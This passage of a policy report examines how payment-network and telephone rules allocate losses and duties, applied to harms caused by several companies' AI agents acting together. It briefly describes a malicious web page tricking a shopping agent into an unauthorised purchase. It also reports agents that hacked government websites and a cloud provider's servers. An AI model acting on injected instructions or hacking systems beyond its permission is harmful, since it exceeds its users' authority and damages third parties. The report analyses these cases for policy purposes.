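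Direct debits in the United States follow different rules, set by Nacha, an association of banks and other payment firms. The bank that sends a debit warrants to the customer's bank that the customer authorised it. Suppose a gym charges $60 to someone who never joined. Her bank refunds her and can normally return the debit to the gym's bank within 60 days. After that, it can still claim for breach of warranty, for up to two years in most consumer cases. The gym's bank owes the $60 even if the gym deceived it, because it chose the gym as a customer and the other bank had no way to check the authorisation.

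American law also limits what consumers can lose. A cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised credit card use. For a lost or stolen debit card, the cap is $50 if she reports it within two business days of finding out and $500 if she takes longer, though she can lose more if she ignores a statement for over 60 days. Most of the loss therefore stays with firms that can invest in security. But these caps cover only payments the customer did not authorise, so they don't help someone tricked into making a payment.

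### Splitting the loss equally in the UK

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most consumers who are tricked in this way. The sending firm refunds the victim and the receiving firm pays it back half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, sets out the terms. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment.) Suppose a caller posing as a police officer persuades a man with dementia to send £10,000 to an account at another bank:

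| | Victim's loss | Sending bank's loss | Receiving bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the scam | £10,000 | nothing | nothing |
| After the refund, normally within five business days | nothing | £10,000 | nothing |
| After the banks settle up | nothing | £5,000 | £5,000 |

The sending bank may deduct up to £100 from a refund and refuse to pay customers who were not cautious enough, but it can do neither if a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The bank does not have to refund more than £85,000. The rule excludes international payments and payments to crypto exchanges.

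The banks split the loss equally, however careless each one was in a particular case. This rule mainly affected receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing before, even though they had given the scammer an account.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims between October 2024 and March 2026, a total of £316 million. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected only 3% because the customer had not taken enough care. There was no sign that people had become much less cautious because they expected a refund.

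Frontier Economics also counted losses that the rule excludes. On that basis, the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%, with large differences between firms. The value of scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

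That estimate is uncertain. Scams involving international payments grew by £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that growth, and scams that victims had not yet reported fell in line with the rest, the result would range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Fraud fell most at firms that started with the highest rates. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the incentives worked, but some of those firms might have improved anyway.

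Newer figures are less encouraging. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports figures from the trade body UK Finance showing that losses from authorised payment fraud rose 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. (The match with the regulator's £316 million is a coincidence.) UK Finance dates a scam by when the firm closed the case, so some may be old, and its figures may include payments that the rule doesn't cover. Even so, they give little reason to think the problem is still shrinking. UK Finance wants stronger obligations on technology and telecoms companies, which owe nothing under the rule although criminals use their services to reach victims.

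### How an agent proves it may pay

*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the American law firm FBT Gibbons, explains why an AI agent that shops for someone does not fit the usual card checks. The standard online check can use up to 150 pieces of data about the buyer's device and behaviour. An agent running in a data centre has no typing rhythm or phone location, so the card issuer's system sends a text message to confirm that a person is present. The agent can't receive the message, so the purchase fails.

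Several companies have designed ways for an agent to show that it has permission. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy noise-cancelling headphones for no more than $400.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records a shopper's permission in signed files called mandates. In the version that FBT Gibbons describes, an intent mandate contains her instructions and a cart mandate lists the chosen items. According to Chargeflow, the protocol now uses a checkout mandate to record the purchase details and her consent, and a payment mandate to record the amount. If a malicious web page tricks her agent into ordering a $900 camera, the order will not match what she signed.

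Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, mainly helps shops tell genuine agents from malicious bots. According to FBT Gibbons, an agent presents a signature showing that the network has approved it, data linking it to a customer the shop may already know, and a signed hash of the payment details.

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives each registered agent an "agentic token", a substitute card number tied to that agent. In March 2026 the company added Verifiable Intent. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes it as linking the customer's identity and instructions to the outcome in one tamper-resistant record. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* presents the record as proof of authorisation for consumers, retailers and issuers.

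These records are much better evidence than an ordinary server log because they include the customer's permission. They show whether an agent broke a clear limit, such as a maximum price, but are less useful when the instructions were incomplete. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every condition the traveller set, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller could argue that a usable connection was an obvious condition, and the signed record cannot show whether he is right.

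### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

In 2026, Visa changed its rules on who bears losses from payments made by AI agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for these payments to 18 April. According to Chargeflow, the 24 October edition goes further than requiring identity checks and special tokens. Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if she had made the payment herself. The provider must obtain her consent, keep the agent within the criteria she set and make an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider from the programme.

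The rule contains no procedure for agent purchases, so issuers still use the ordinary reason codes, and it cannot remove rights that cardholders have by law. Goodwin explains that American law generally treats a debit payment as authorised if the customer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent exceeded her instructions. The rules for credit cards are similar, so the $50 cap probably won't help a credit card customer. But she can still dispute goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If her bank upholds the complaint, the shop usually ends up paying.

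For the $400 headphones, the likely results are:

| What happened | Who probably bears the $400 |
|---|---|
| A thief bought them through a registered agent, with a network token and authentication | Issuer |
| A thief's agent entered stolen card details, without authentication | Merchant |
| The customer's agent ordered the wrong model, and the shop delivered what it ordered | Cardholder under Visa's new rule, but the merchant if the issuer upholds a complaint about the goods |
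| The customer's agent paid in stablecoins, a type of digital currency, outside the card networks | Customer, because there is normally no chargeback |

The right-hand column does not include the agent's provider, meaning the company that built or ran it. Chargeflow found no card rule that makes the provider liable for a chargeback, and under the terms for ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, OpenAI does not fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. The customer or the shop could still sue the provider, but would face the liability caps and disclaimers described in the previous section. This seems a poor result if the aim is to place losses on whoever can prevent them, because the provider is the only one of these companies that can fix an agent that keeps misreading orders.

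American Express promised in April 2026 to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. It can do this more easily than Visa because it issues many of its own cards and doesn't need thousands of banks to agree. It did not say in its announcement whether merchants will share the cost. FBT Gibbons found nothing about agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. In June 2026 Mastercard introduced a version of Agent Pay for payments between machines, with enforced spending limits and "guaranteed settlement". This guarantees that the seller gets paid but does not help a buyer whose agent chose badly. Reshmi Suresh, who runs agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, thinks it is largely undecided who bears the loss (Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*).

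### What would work for other agents

Paying the victim first would be the most useful idea to copy. The man who lost £10,000 did not have to find the receiving bank, obtain its logs or prove that it was careless. His own bank paid him, and the two banks dealt with the rest. IMDA's working group considered something similar for agents, but it would have had to choose which company pays first. That choice is easy in a payment network, because the victim is nearly always a customer of one of the members.

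The chip rule could also work for agents. A marketplace could list a few safeguards, such as signed handoff records or a limit on repeated orders, and make any company that skipped one bear the losses that safeguard would have prevented. Companies would know their risk in advance, and nobody would need an expert to argue about whether a company had taken reasonable care.

Card networks also deal with insolvency better than most proposals for agents do. When a shop cannot pay what it owes, its acquirer pays. A marketplace could similarly admit a small deployer only if a bank or insurer agreed to pay when the deployer could not. The bank or insurer would then have a reason to check the deployer, and the marketplace could expel members that caused too many losses.

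Other features of payment networks are harder to reproduce. A chargeback can return at most the price of the purchase. If the $400 headphones catch fire and burn down the customer's house, she can get $400 back through the network but has to sue for the loss of the house. Agents that control physical equipment can easily cause losses much larger than any payment between them.

Payment networks also have an operator that can move money between members and exclude those who refuse to pay, but there is no such operator for agents that meet in what Reid and colleagues call an open environment.

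Finally, payment disputes are numerous and similar. British firms handled about 301,500 qualifying scam claims in 18 months, so a bank that pays too much under the equal split in one case will often pay too little in another. Harms caused by interactions between AI agents are likely to be rarer and more varied, so a company that pays half of a large loss it barely contributed to may never have another case in which the equal split favors it.

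### A payment-style rulebook for the cold store

An ordinary chargeback would not help the clinic. It could at most reverse the payments for A's early orders, and the money would go back to A.

But the building's owner could adapt the payment networks' approach when writing the rulebook suggested in the previous section. The owner has a contract with the clinic and controls access to the booking system, so it could act as both the victim's bank and the network. It would promise to pay the clinic the $900,000 promptly, then recover the money from the members. A company that had skipped a listed safeguard would bear the whole loss that the safeguard would have prevented. If no company had skipped one, A, B and C would pay equal shares.

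| Rule for dividing the loss | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list requires C to check that a bay is empty | nothing | nothing | $900,000 |
| The list does not include that check | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Shapley value, for comparison | $350,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |

The first rule would also give C a financial reason to run the $25,000 check. If C skipped it, C would bear the full expected loss of $45,000 a year, instead of $17,500 under the Shapley shares.

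The list only helps if someone adds the check before the vaccines spoil. When American networks introduced the chip rule, other countries had been using chip cards for years, and it was well known what the cards prevented. The owner of a cold store would have no comparable history with these three agents. The owner could add the check after the first loss, but the companies would have to split that loss equally, and B would pay $100,000 more than its Shapley share.

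The owner would also need $900,000 at short notice. Contributions of $15,000 a year from each company would cover the expected loss, but the fund would take 20 years to reach $900,000. The owner would therefore have to buy insurance or limit what it promises. If it copied the British limit and promised at most $85,000, the clinic would have to sue A, B and C for the other $815,000.

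## How telephone networks assign duties between firms

American telephone rules mainly set out what each company has to do in advance, whereas payment network rules mainly assign losses after they happen. A phone call often crosses several companies' networks, much as a job can pass between several companies' AI agents. Some phone companies are rivals that would rather not connect, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, required them to do so, subject to technical and legal conditions.

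### Letting other firms' equipment connect

In the 1960s AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, banned customers from attaching any device it had not supplied. The inventor Thomas Carter sold about 3,500 Carterfones, which connected telephone callers to people on mobile radios. AT&T and other telephone companies warned customers that they could face penalties for using one.

AT&T argued that a company responsible for the whole telephone system needed absolute control over every part of it. It said outside devices would divide that responsibility, and their makers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments. It relied on a 1956 court ruling about the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece. That ruling let customers use their telephones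 in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The FCC struck down AT&T's ban on outside devices because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. Telephone companies could still block devices that caused harm, and could set reasonable standards. If a company later revised its standards, the owner of an outdated device had to adapt it or stop using it.

It took years to settle how to tell harmful devices from harmless ones. Critics complained to the FCC that AT&T's replacement rules still banned customers' own signalling units, even harmless ones. In 1973 state regulators studied 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' equipment had made telephone service worse. But according to History of Computer Communications, they had to get their data from AT&T, which hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision. Anyone investigating failures of AI agents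 could face the same difficulty, because the companies with the best records also have an interest in what those records show.

The FCC adopted a registration programme in 1975, known as Part 68 after its place in the federal rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* lists the four harms that a device must not cause:

- electrical danger to telephone company staff
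- damage to telephone company equipment
- faults in billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the device's user and the people on that user's calls.

A manufacturer can either declare that its device complies or have a certification body approve it, which normally involves testing one sample. A label on the device and an entry in a public database let others identify the party responsible for it. Anyone who modifies the device without that party's permission usually becomes responsible instead. A telephone company can temporarily cut off a customer whose device harms the network, but it must tell the customer how to complain and give them a chance to fix the problem.

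The government no longer writes most of the technical standards. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of them with a few pages of principles and left the details to industry bodies. The FCC kept the power to enforce the rules and hear appeals.

The rule on modifications would suit agents well because it would settle many arguments between a system provider and a deployer that had changed the agent's instructions. The power to disconnect would also be useful. If the cold store's owner had suspended B's agent as soon as orders sped up and used a plain stock count instead, the clinic's loss could have stayed at $300,000.

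However, Part 68 approves devices one at a time. A customer who combines several approved devices only has to give the telephone company their details if it asks. This is probably enough for telephones, because a standard can limit what each device does to the line whatever else the customer plugs in. But the cold-store agents would each have passed such a test and still caused harm together.

### Making rival carriers connect

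A new telephone company with 1,000 customers has little to sell unless those customers can call the millions of people on established networks. The established companies have much less to gain from connecting. Before the FCC allowed MCI to build a competing service in 1969, existing carriers had indicated they would not voluntarily provide the local lines MCI's customers needed. The FCC therefore kept the case open so that MCI could ask it to order a connection, according to a court ruling published by Justia.

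Section 251 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires every carrier to connect with others, directly or indirectly. Established local companies must also offer a connection at any technically feasible point, on reasonable terms and of the same quality they give themselves. Under section 252, the companies first try to negotiate an agreement. Between 135 and 160 days after the original request, either company can ask the state regulator to arbitrate if they haven't agreed. The regulator must approve the final agreement, which then becomes public.

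Much of the preparation is technical. The *Next Generation Interconnection Interoperability (NGIIF) Reference Document* (2011) from ATIS, an industry standards body, recommends a minimum set of tests for connecting two signalling networks, which carry the messages that set up calls. Any further tests belong in the agreement between the two companies. ATIS's *Network Interconnection Interoperability (NIIF) Reference Document Part III* (2008) also advises companies to tell each other where their equipment is known to depart from the standard. Companies connecting their agents could easily do the same. For example, C could have told the others that its agent treated "no booking" as "empty bay".

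The agreements leave most losses where they fall. BellSouth's standard agreements from the early 2000s contained these terms:

- A company that performed a service carelessly owed the other only a credit for the cost of that service.
- Neither company owed the other for indirect losses, such as lost profits, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.
- Neither was liable for the mistakes of another carrier that provided part of the service.
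- The company receiving a service had to cover claims that its own customers made against the company providing it.

Suppose a rival rented 10,000 lines from BellSouth for $20 a month each, and a careless error cut them all off for a day. BellSouth would owe the rival a credit of about $6,700. If a shop on one of those lines lost $50,000 in sales and sued BellSouth, the rival would have to cover the claim. Under these terms, each company dealt with its own customers and could predict its costs, but the customers bore most of the loss. The terms would not help someone who isn't a customer of any company involved, such as the clinic.

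### The outages of 1991

In June and July 1991 a software error cut off telephone service in several parts of the United States. The error was in signal transfer points, the computers that route signalling messages, which a company called DSC Communications had supplied. Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991) lists the main outages:

| Date | Area | Customers | Duration |
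|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Washington, DC, Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia | 5 million | 8 hours |
| 26 June | Los Angeles | 3 million | 3 hours |
| 1 July | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 6 hours |
| 1 July | San Francisco | 2.4 million | 4 minutes |
| 2 July | Pittsburgh | The same 1 million | 3 hours |

The total of more than 12 million customers seems to count those in Pittsburgh twice.

A DSC programmer had typed a 6 instead of a D in a short correction to the software. DSC also told Congress that three binary digits were wrong. The two explanations are consistent if the characters were hexadecimal, because 6 then stands for 0110 and D for 1101, which differ in three places. DSC had skipped its usual four months of testing because the change was so small, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in Zubairi's *To Test or Not to Test the Software*.

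The computers were supposed to route calls around minor failures, such as a broken circuit board. Instead, they responded by sending floods of faulty messages. These crowded out the messages that set up calls, and the system shut down.

One supplier's product was faulty, so this was not an interaction harm in the sense used here. The links between the computers turned a small fault into a large one. DSC had also sent the software change to five of the seven regional telephone companies, so those companies shared a weakness even where their networks did not affect each other. Agents from different companies can likewise share a weakness if they run on the same model.

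The telephone companies had not warned one another. Los Angeles had already suffered an outage on 10 June, but key staff at Bell Atlantic, which served Washington and Pittsburgh, did not know about it. FCC investigators thought the companies could have avoided or at least reduced the later outages by sharing information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms’ Failure to Share Information*.

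*Future directions for national interoperability testing for network integrity* (Lewin and Branflick, 1994) describes an industry-wide programme that tested linked signalling networks together. The tests were kept separate from live traffic and used realistic conditions and deliberate disruption. They closely resembled the joint tests of agents described earlier, so competitors can evidently run such tests. But telephone companies had a common signalling standard to test against, and there is no comparable standard for how agents behave.

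**Outage reports.** Before 1992 nobody, including the FCC, knew how often large outages happened. Congress's auditors, the GAO, had to survey the companies to find out. Their report, *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), counted 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or more. Software problems caused 20% of the outages but accounted for 53% of the customers affected, largely because a single outage hit 21.7 million.

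Since April 1992, telephone companies have had to report large outages to the FCC. Under *Disruptions to Communications* in the current Code of Federal Regulations, a company generally has 120 minutes to notify the FCC after discovering a reportable outage, 72 hours to file a first report and 30 days to file a final one. If the signalling connection between two companies fails for at least 30 minutes, both have to report it, so the FCC gets both companies' accounts without first deciding who was at fault.

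A similar rule for agents would be valuable because public records show little about how often companies' agents cause losses together. But the telephone rule would need two changes. The FCC normally keeps the reports confidential, so a victim could not rely on seeing them. The rule also exempts equipment makers that do not run or maintain networks, probably including suppliers like DSC. A reporting duty for agents should also cover system providers and model developers, since they may notice the same failure at several deployers.

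### Vouching for a call

Newer telephone rules deal with illegal robocalls, automated calls that often come from scammers using false numbers. Under a 2019 law, American providers had to introduce a system called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by June 2021, though some got extensions. The caller's provider attaches a signed token containing the caller's number, the number called, the time and one of three levels of attestation. The recipient's provider checks the signature.

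Agents could use similar levels for data. The last column of this table shows how they might apply to company B's stock figure:

| Level | What the telephone provider vouches for | Equivalent for B's stock figure |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, who is entitled to use the number | B counted the pallets itself |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer is entitled to use the number | B counted the pallets but adjusted the figure because of A's orders |
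| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network | B passed on a figure that it could not check |

The figure of 340 pallets would get the middle level, so A would know that the figure was more than a physical count. This could have stopped the loop, but only if A had told its agent not to bring orders forward based on adjusted figures.

Attestation covers the number, not what the caller says, so a scammer who calls from a number they are entitled to use can get the highest level. A call can also lose its token when it passes through an older network. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that providers block unauthenticated calls in the standard internet format at every point along the route, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

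### Refusing calls from unlisted providers

The FCC also keeps a public register of telephone providers, the Robocall Mitigation Database, which contains over 11,000 filings according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Each provider has to identify its business and describe what it does to prevent illegal calls. Other providers may accept calls directly from a provider only if it is listed, and they must take reasonable steps to make sure it isn't sending them large numbers of illegal calls. Each company therefore has to check the companies that send it calls directly, much as an acquirer has to vet the shops whose card payments it handles.

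A provider removed from the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database is in effect cut off from the American telephone network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025). The FCC removed 185 providers in early August 2025 (Quirk, *FCC Removes Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers From The Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2025) and another 1,203 later that month (Roth Jackson, *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes An Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers*, 2025). On 2 September 2026, it removed 14 more and gave other providers two days to start blocking their calls (FCC, 2026).

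These removals show that the FCC is willing to use its power, but also that many companies joined the database without meeting the database's requirements. In July 2026 the FCC was still looking for ways to stop dishonest providers from joining, or from rejoining after removal. A register of companies that deploy AI agents would need checks on new entrants for the same reason.

### Tracing a call back to its source

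Traceback follows a suspicious call from provider to provider until it reaches the source, as the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) explains. The Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, does this under the FCC's supervision. Suppose a woman gets a recorded call from someone pretending to be her bank:

1. The group asks her telephone provider which company passed it the call.
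2. The provider has 24 hours to answer. The clock starts only during business hours, then runs overnight but stops for weekends and federal holidays.
3. The group puts the same question to the company that the provider names, and continues up the chain.
4. The trace ends at the provider whose customer made the call, or at a company that can't or won't answer.
5. The authorities can use the result to fine a company or remove it from the database.

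About half of traces in 2020 ended with a foreign source, and the share was lower in 2025, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. The Industry Traceback Group (ITG) traces only a sample of suspicious calls, so the foreign share of all illegal calls may differ.

Illegal calls have become less common but remain a problem. Bercu (2025), who runs the traceback group, told Congress that complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls had fallen by more than 77% from their 2018 peak of over 230,000. Scam robocalls were about 50% below their March 2021 peak. It is hard to tell how much traceback or any other single measure contributed, and some scammers may have switched to text messages. The decline in complaints may also depend on what is counted. *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*, in In Compliance Magazine, gives 906,622 complaints for 2020 to 2024 under four parts of the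 2019 law, or about 181,000 a year.

### What would work for agents

A duty to answer trace requests would help the clinic most. A tracing body could ask C where its agent got the booking data, then ask whoever runs the booking system which company changed the bookings. That would lead to A, which would name B as the source of its stock figures. With 24 hours for each answer, the clinic could identify every company involved within about four working days, without going to court. It would still need the handoff logs to find out what each agent did.

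The trace would not end at B, however, because B's agent had been responding to A's orders. Tracing would identify the companies without showing which of them to blame, since a feedback loop doesn't have a single source as a telephone call does. The tracing body would also have to accept requests from victims, whereas the duty to answer in the telephone system applies to requests from the authorities and the traceback group.

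Refusing messages from unregistered companies works well only if those companies have no other way in. A call cannot reach an American telephone without passing through a provider that has to follow the FCC's rules. But an agent that one company refuses to deal with can still contact thousands of others over the internet, or affect them through public prices without sending any message. The telephone approach therefore suits a marketplace, or a building like the cold store where the owner controls access to the booking system. It is much less suited to what Reid and colleagues call an open environment.

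Telephone standards are also far more stable. A telephone that passes its test will behave the same way for years, whereas a deployer can change an agent's behaviour overnight by switching models. Agents would therefore need limits that still apply when the model changes.

The greatest difference is that a telephone company only has to connect the call and, under the newer rules, help establish who made it. It does not have to judge whether callers are telling the truth. In the cold store, the danger came from what the messages meant and how the agents reacted to them. The vaccines would still have spoilt even if A, B and C had registered their agents, signed every message and answered every trace request on time. Preventing the loss would have required a rule about conduct, such as one requiring C to check that a bay is empty before cutting the cooling.

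### Duties without compensation

People who suffer a loss seldom receive compensation under telephone rules. After an AT&T outage in January 1990, the company's chairman said it had no legal duty to reimburse businesses for their losses, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. He promised to consider customers' cases individually and planned to offer a day of discounted calls. In autumn 1991 another AT&T failure disrupted air traffic control around New York, delaying or cancelling 1,174 flights and affecting 85,000 passengers, according to GAO. Most of those passengers probably lost only time or money, and negligence law rarely compensates such losses. The reporting rules introduced afterwards gave them no right to payment, and FCC fines go to the government.

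Robocalls are a partial exception. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 lets people claim $500 for each call that breaks certain rules, and up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing. They don't have to prove how much the call cost them, but they usually have to claim from whoever made the call or had it made, not from the companies that carried it. A fixed sum also works better for many small harms than for one large one. At $500 per violation, the clinic would need 1,800 violations to recover its $900,000.

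A duty can help a victim even if it comes with no right to payment. In many American states, breaking a safety rule counts as negligence or as evidence of it, provided the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a rule had required C to check its bays, the clinic could have used the missing check to prove carelessness instead of arguing about what a reasonable company would have done.

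## Choosing a liability rule before the harm occurs

If A, B and C all took reasonable care, the clinic bears its $900,000 loss under negligence law. Legislators could change that by setting a rule in advance for who pays when agents from several companies cause harm together. They would have to decide whether a victim must still prove that a company was careless, and which company the victim can claim from first.

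### Starting with the orchestrator

Srinivasan focuses mainly on agents that combine without anyone choosing the combination. Besides mandatory handoff logs, she suggests three rules that legislators could add to laws like California's AB 316: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility.

The presumption makes most sense when the orchestrator wrote the instructions that clashed. Suppose an orchestrator asks one company's agent to book a lorry and another's to load it. The orchestrator never mentions vaccines to the first agent, which books an unrefrigerated lorry. The second agent loads vaccines onto it, and they spoil. The vaccines' owner could sue the orchestrator's developer without first working out which agent went wrong. The developer could rebut the presumption, perhaps by proving that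 one of the other agents ignored its instructions.

The developer may never have heard of the agents its software picked, but it can restrict the software to agents it has vetted and require their companies to cover any losses they cause. This argument for holding the developer liable is weaker if the developer only supplies general-purpose software that another company configures and runs. It would then be fairer to presume that the company running the orchestrator is liable.

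Neither version would help the clinic, because the cold store has no orchestrator. Companies could also avoid the presumption by letting their agents find one another.

A default rule of joint liability would cover agents that interact as equals. It can make the richest company pay the other companies' shares, but several liability would leave the victim to bear any unpaid shares. The clinic would still have to prove carelessness unless legislators also removed that requirement.

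### Liability without proof of fault

IMDA's working group considered removing the requirement to prove fault. Under one version of strict liability, a defined set of companies, such as the model developer, system provider and deployer, would share liability. One of them would pay the victim and then recover the others' shares. The clinic would have to show that the agents had contributed to its loss, but not that C should have checked the bays. The handoff logs would then matter mostly to the companies, when they divided the compensation among themselves.

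The group did not agree on whether this suits agents. Some members thought an agent that behaves unexpectedly resembles the water that escaped in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Others hesitated to call agents dangerous, and worried that companies would stay out of some markets if they faced unlimited claims. A possible compromise was to limit strict liability in one of several ways. If it applied to the three deployers, the limits would have these effects:

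| Limit on strict liability | Effect in the cold-store case |
|---|---|
| Only high-risk uses | C is probably liable, because cutting the cooling can ruin goods. A and B probably are not |
| A cap, for example $250,000 per company | The clinic recovers at most $750,000 |
| Only companies one hop from the loss | C is liable |
| Only companies within two hops | A and C are liable |
| Only dealings between businesses and consumers | Nobody is liable to the clinic |

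The group did not define a hop. The table counts one hop for each step between an agent's action and the loss. C's agent cut the cooling, A's agent changed the bookings that C's agent read, and B's agent changed the figures that A's agent read.

Members also objected that strict liability treats a company that tests its agents the same as one that doesn't. Others replied that both companies chose to use agents they knew to be unpredictable. A better reply is that the careful company will usually have fewer losses to pay for. But if the three cold-store companies shared the loss by the Shapley value, none would save enough to justify its own precaution.

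The one-hop limit works better here because C would bear the whole expected loss, which is more than its check costs. But the limit works only if the last agent can detect the danger. If C's agent had checked each bay with a sensor run by B, and B's software had falsely reported the bays as empty, C would still have to pay under the one-hop limit and B would owe nothing.

### The platform or the group as defendant

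A marketplace or shared database often has an operator that decides which agents may connect. Making that operator liable would give the victim one obvious company to sue. In the cold store, the operator would be the building's owner.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a graph of how people, organisations and AI systems influenced one another, which could help to judge such a claim. In the cold store, the graph could show that the booking system connected A's orders to C's cooling, even though A and C had never dealt with each other.

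The operator can notice that orders keep speeding up, and can suspend an agent, even if, as it might argue, it only passes data along like a telephone company and cannot tell whether the data is true. A reasonable rule would make it liable for failing to use the controls it has. This rule would require some proof of fault, so it would be less favorable to victims than strict liability. An open environment may also have no operator to sue.

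*Distributional AGI Safety* raises the possibility of treating a group of agents as a single legal entity. The law already treats a company this way, so its creditors can sue it without working out which employee caused their loss. If A, B and C had registered their agents as a group, the clinic could sue the group, and the three companies would have agreed beforehand how to divide the cost.

Mukherjee and Chang draw a parallel with Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. If the master had not ordered the transaction, creditors could generally claim from him only up to the fund's value. A group of agents with its own fund would have the same weakness as a shell company, because the clinic could collect no more than the fund held. Legislators could require a minimum fund or insurance, but agents that interact for only ten seconds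 would have almost no time to register. Idaho and Utah also forbid legal personhood for AI, so a group's legal entity there would have to be an ordinary company or partnership formed by the agents' owners.

### Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund

Strict liability does little for victims if the liable company cannot pay. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies therefore thought, in its 2019 report, that compulsory insurance could suit technologies that may cause frequent or severe harm, especially if their operators could not pay victims themselves. It also suggested compensation funds for victims who are entitled to damages but cannot collect them.

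In Britain, drivers must have insurance, and insurers finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar body could compensate people harmed by AI agents that nobody can trace to a company.

A fund can collect some of its money after harm occurs. Under the American Price-Anderson Act, nuclear plant operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, they all contribute afterwards. If 200 companies joined such a scheme for agents, a loss of $900,000 would cost each of them $4,500. But a fault in a widely used model could affect most members at once, so they might all have to pay when they could least afford it.

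Critics of such funds argue that equal contributions make careful companies pay for careless ones. Insurers can partly solve this by charging riskier companies more. A fund can also pay the victim and then sue the company responsible, as the Motor Insurers' Bureau does with uninsured drivers. But insurers may not sell the cover, since many are now excluding AI from their ordinary policies. If they refused, compulsory insurance would in effect ban the agents that needed it, unless the government agreed to cover part of the risk.

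### Proposals in Washington

American politicians took up the issue after AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had hacked government websites and other companies. The Trump administration mostly wants to rely on lawsuits. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October a White House task force warned AI companies that they must disclose security incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

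This position has some support from IMDA's group, most of whom thought existing law, with some adaptation, could deal with many cases. But experts cited in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) doubt that American law covers rogue agents, and the gap is wider when no agent went rogue. The administration's approach does not address harm involving several companies at once. In the cold store example, it would leave the clinic with the negligence claim it already has.

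A House bill described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) would direct NIST to write security standards for agents within a year. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but a court could still treat them as evidence of what a careful company does.

**The Hawley–Murphy bill.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 1 October 2026). The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) calls it the AI Agent Accountability Act and describes it as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers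 would face the same liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

The bill could apply to the developer and the operator of the same agent, but it seems to have no rule for losses that several agents cause together. It might have helped cloud provider Z sue the developer of Alice's assistant, which hacked Z's servers. It would not help the clinic, because none of the cold-store agents hacked anything.

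Existing hacking law is hard to apply to agents because prosecutors often have to prove intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this point at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He thought state tort law and the FTC's powers over unfair business practices could also be used against AI companies, but urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

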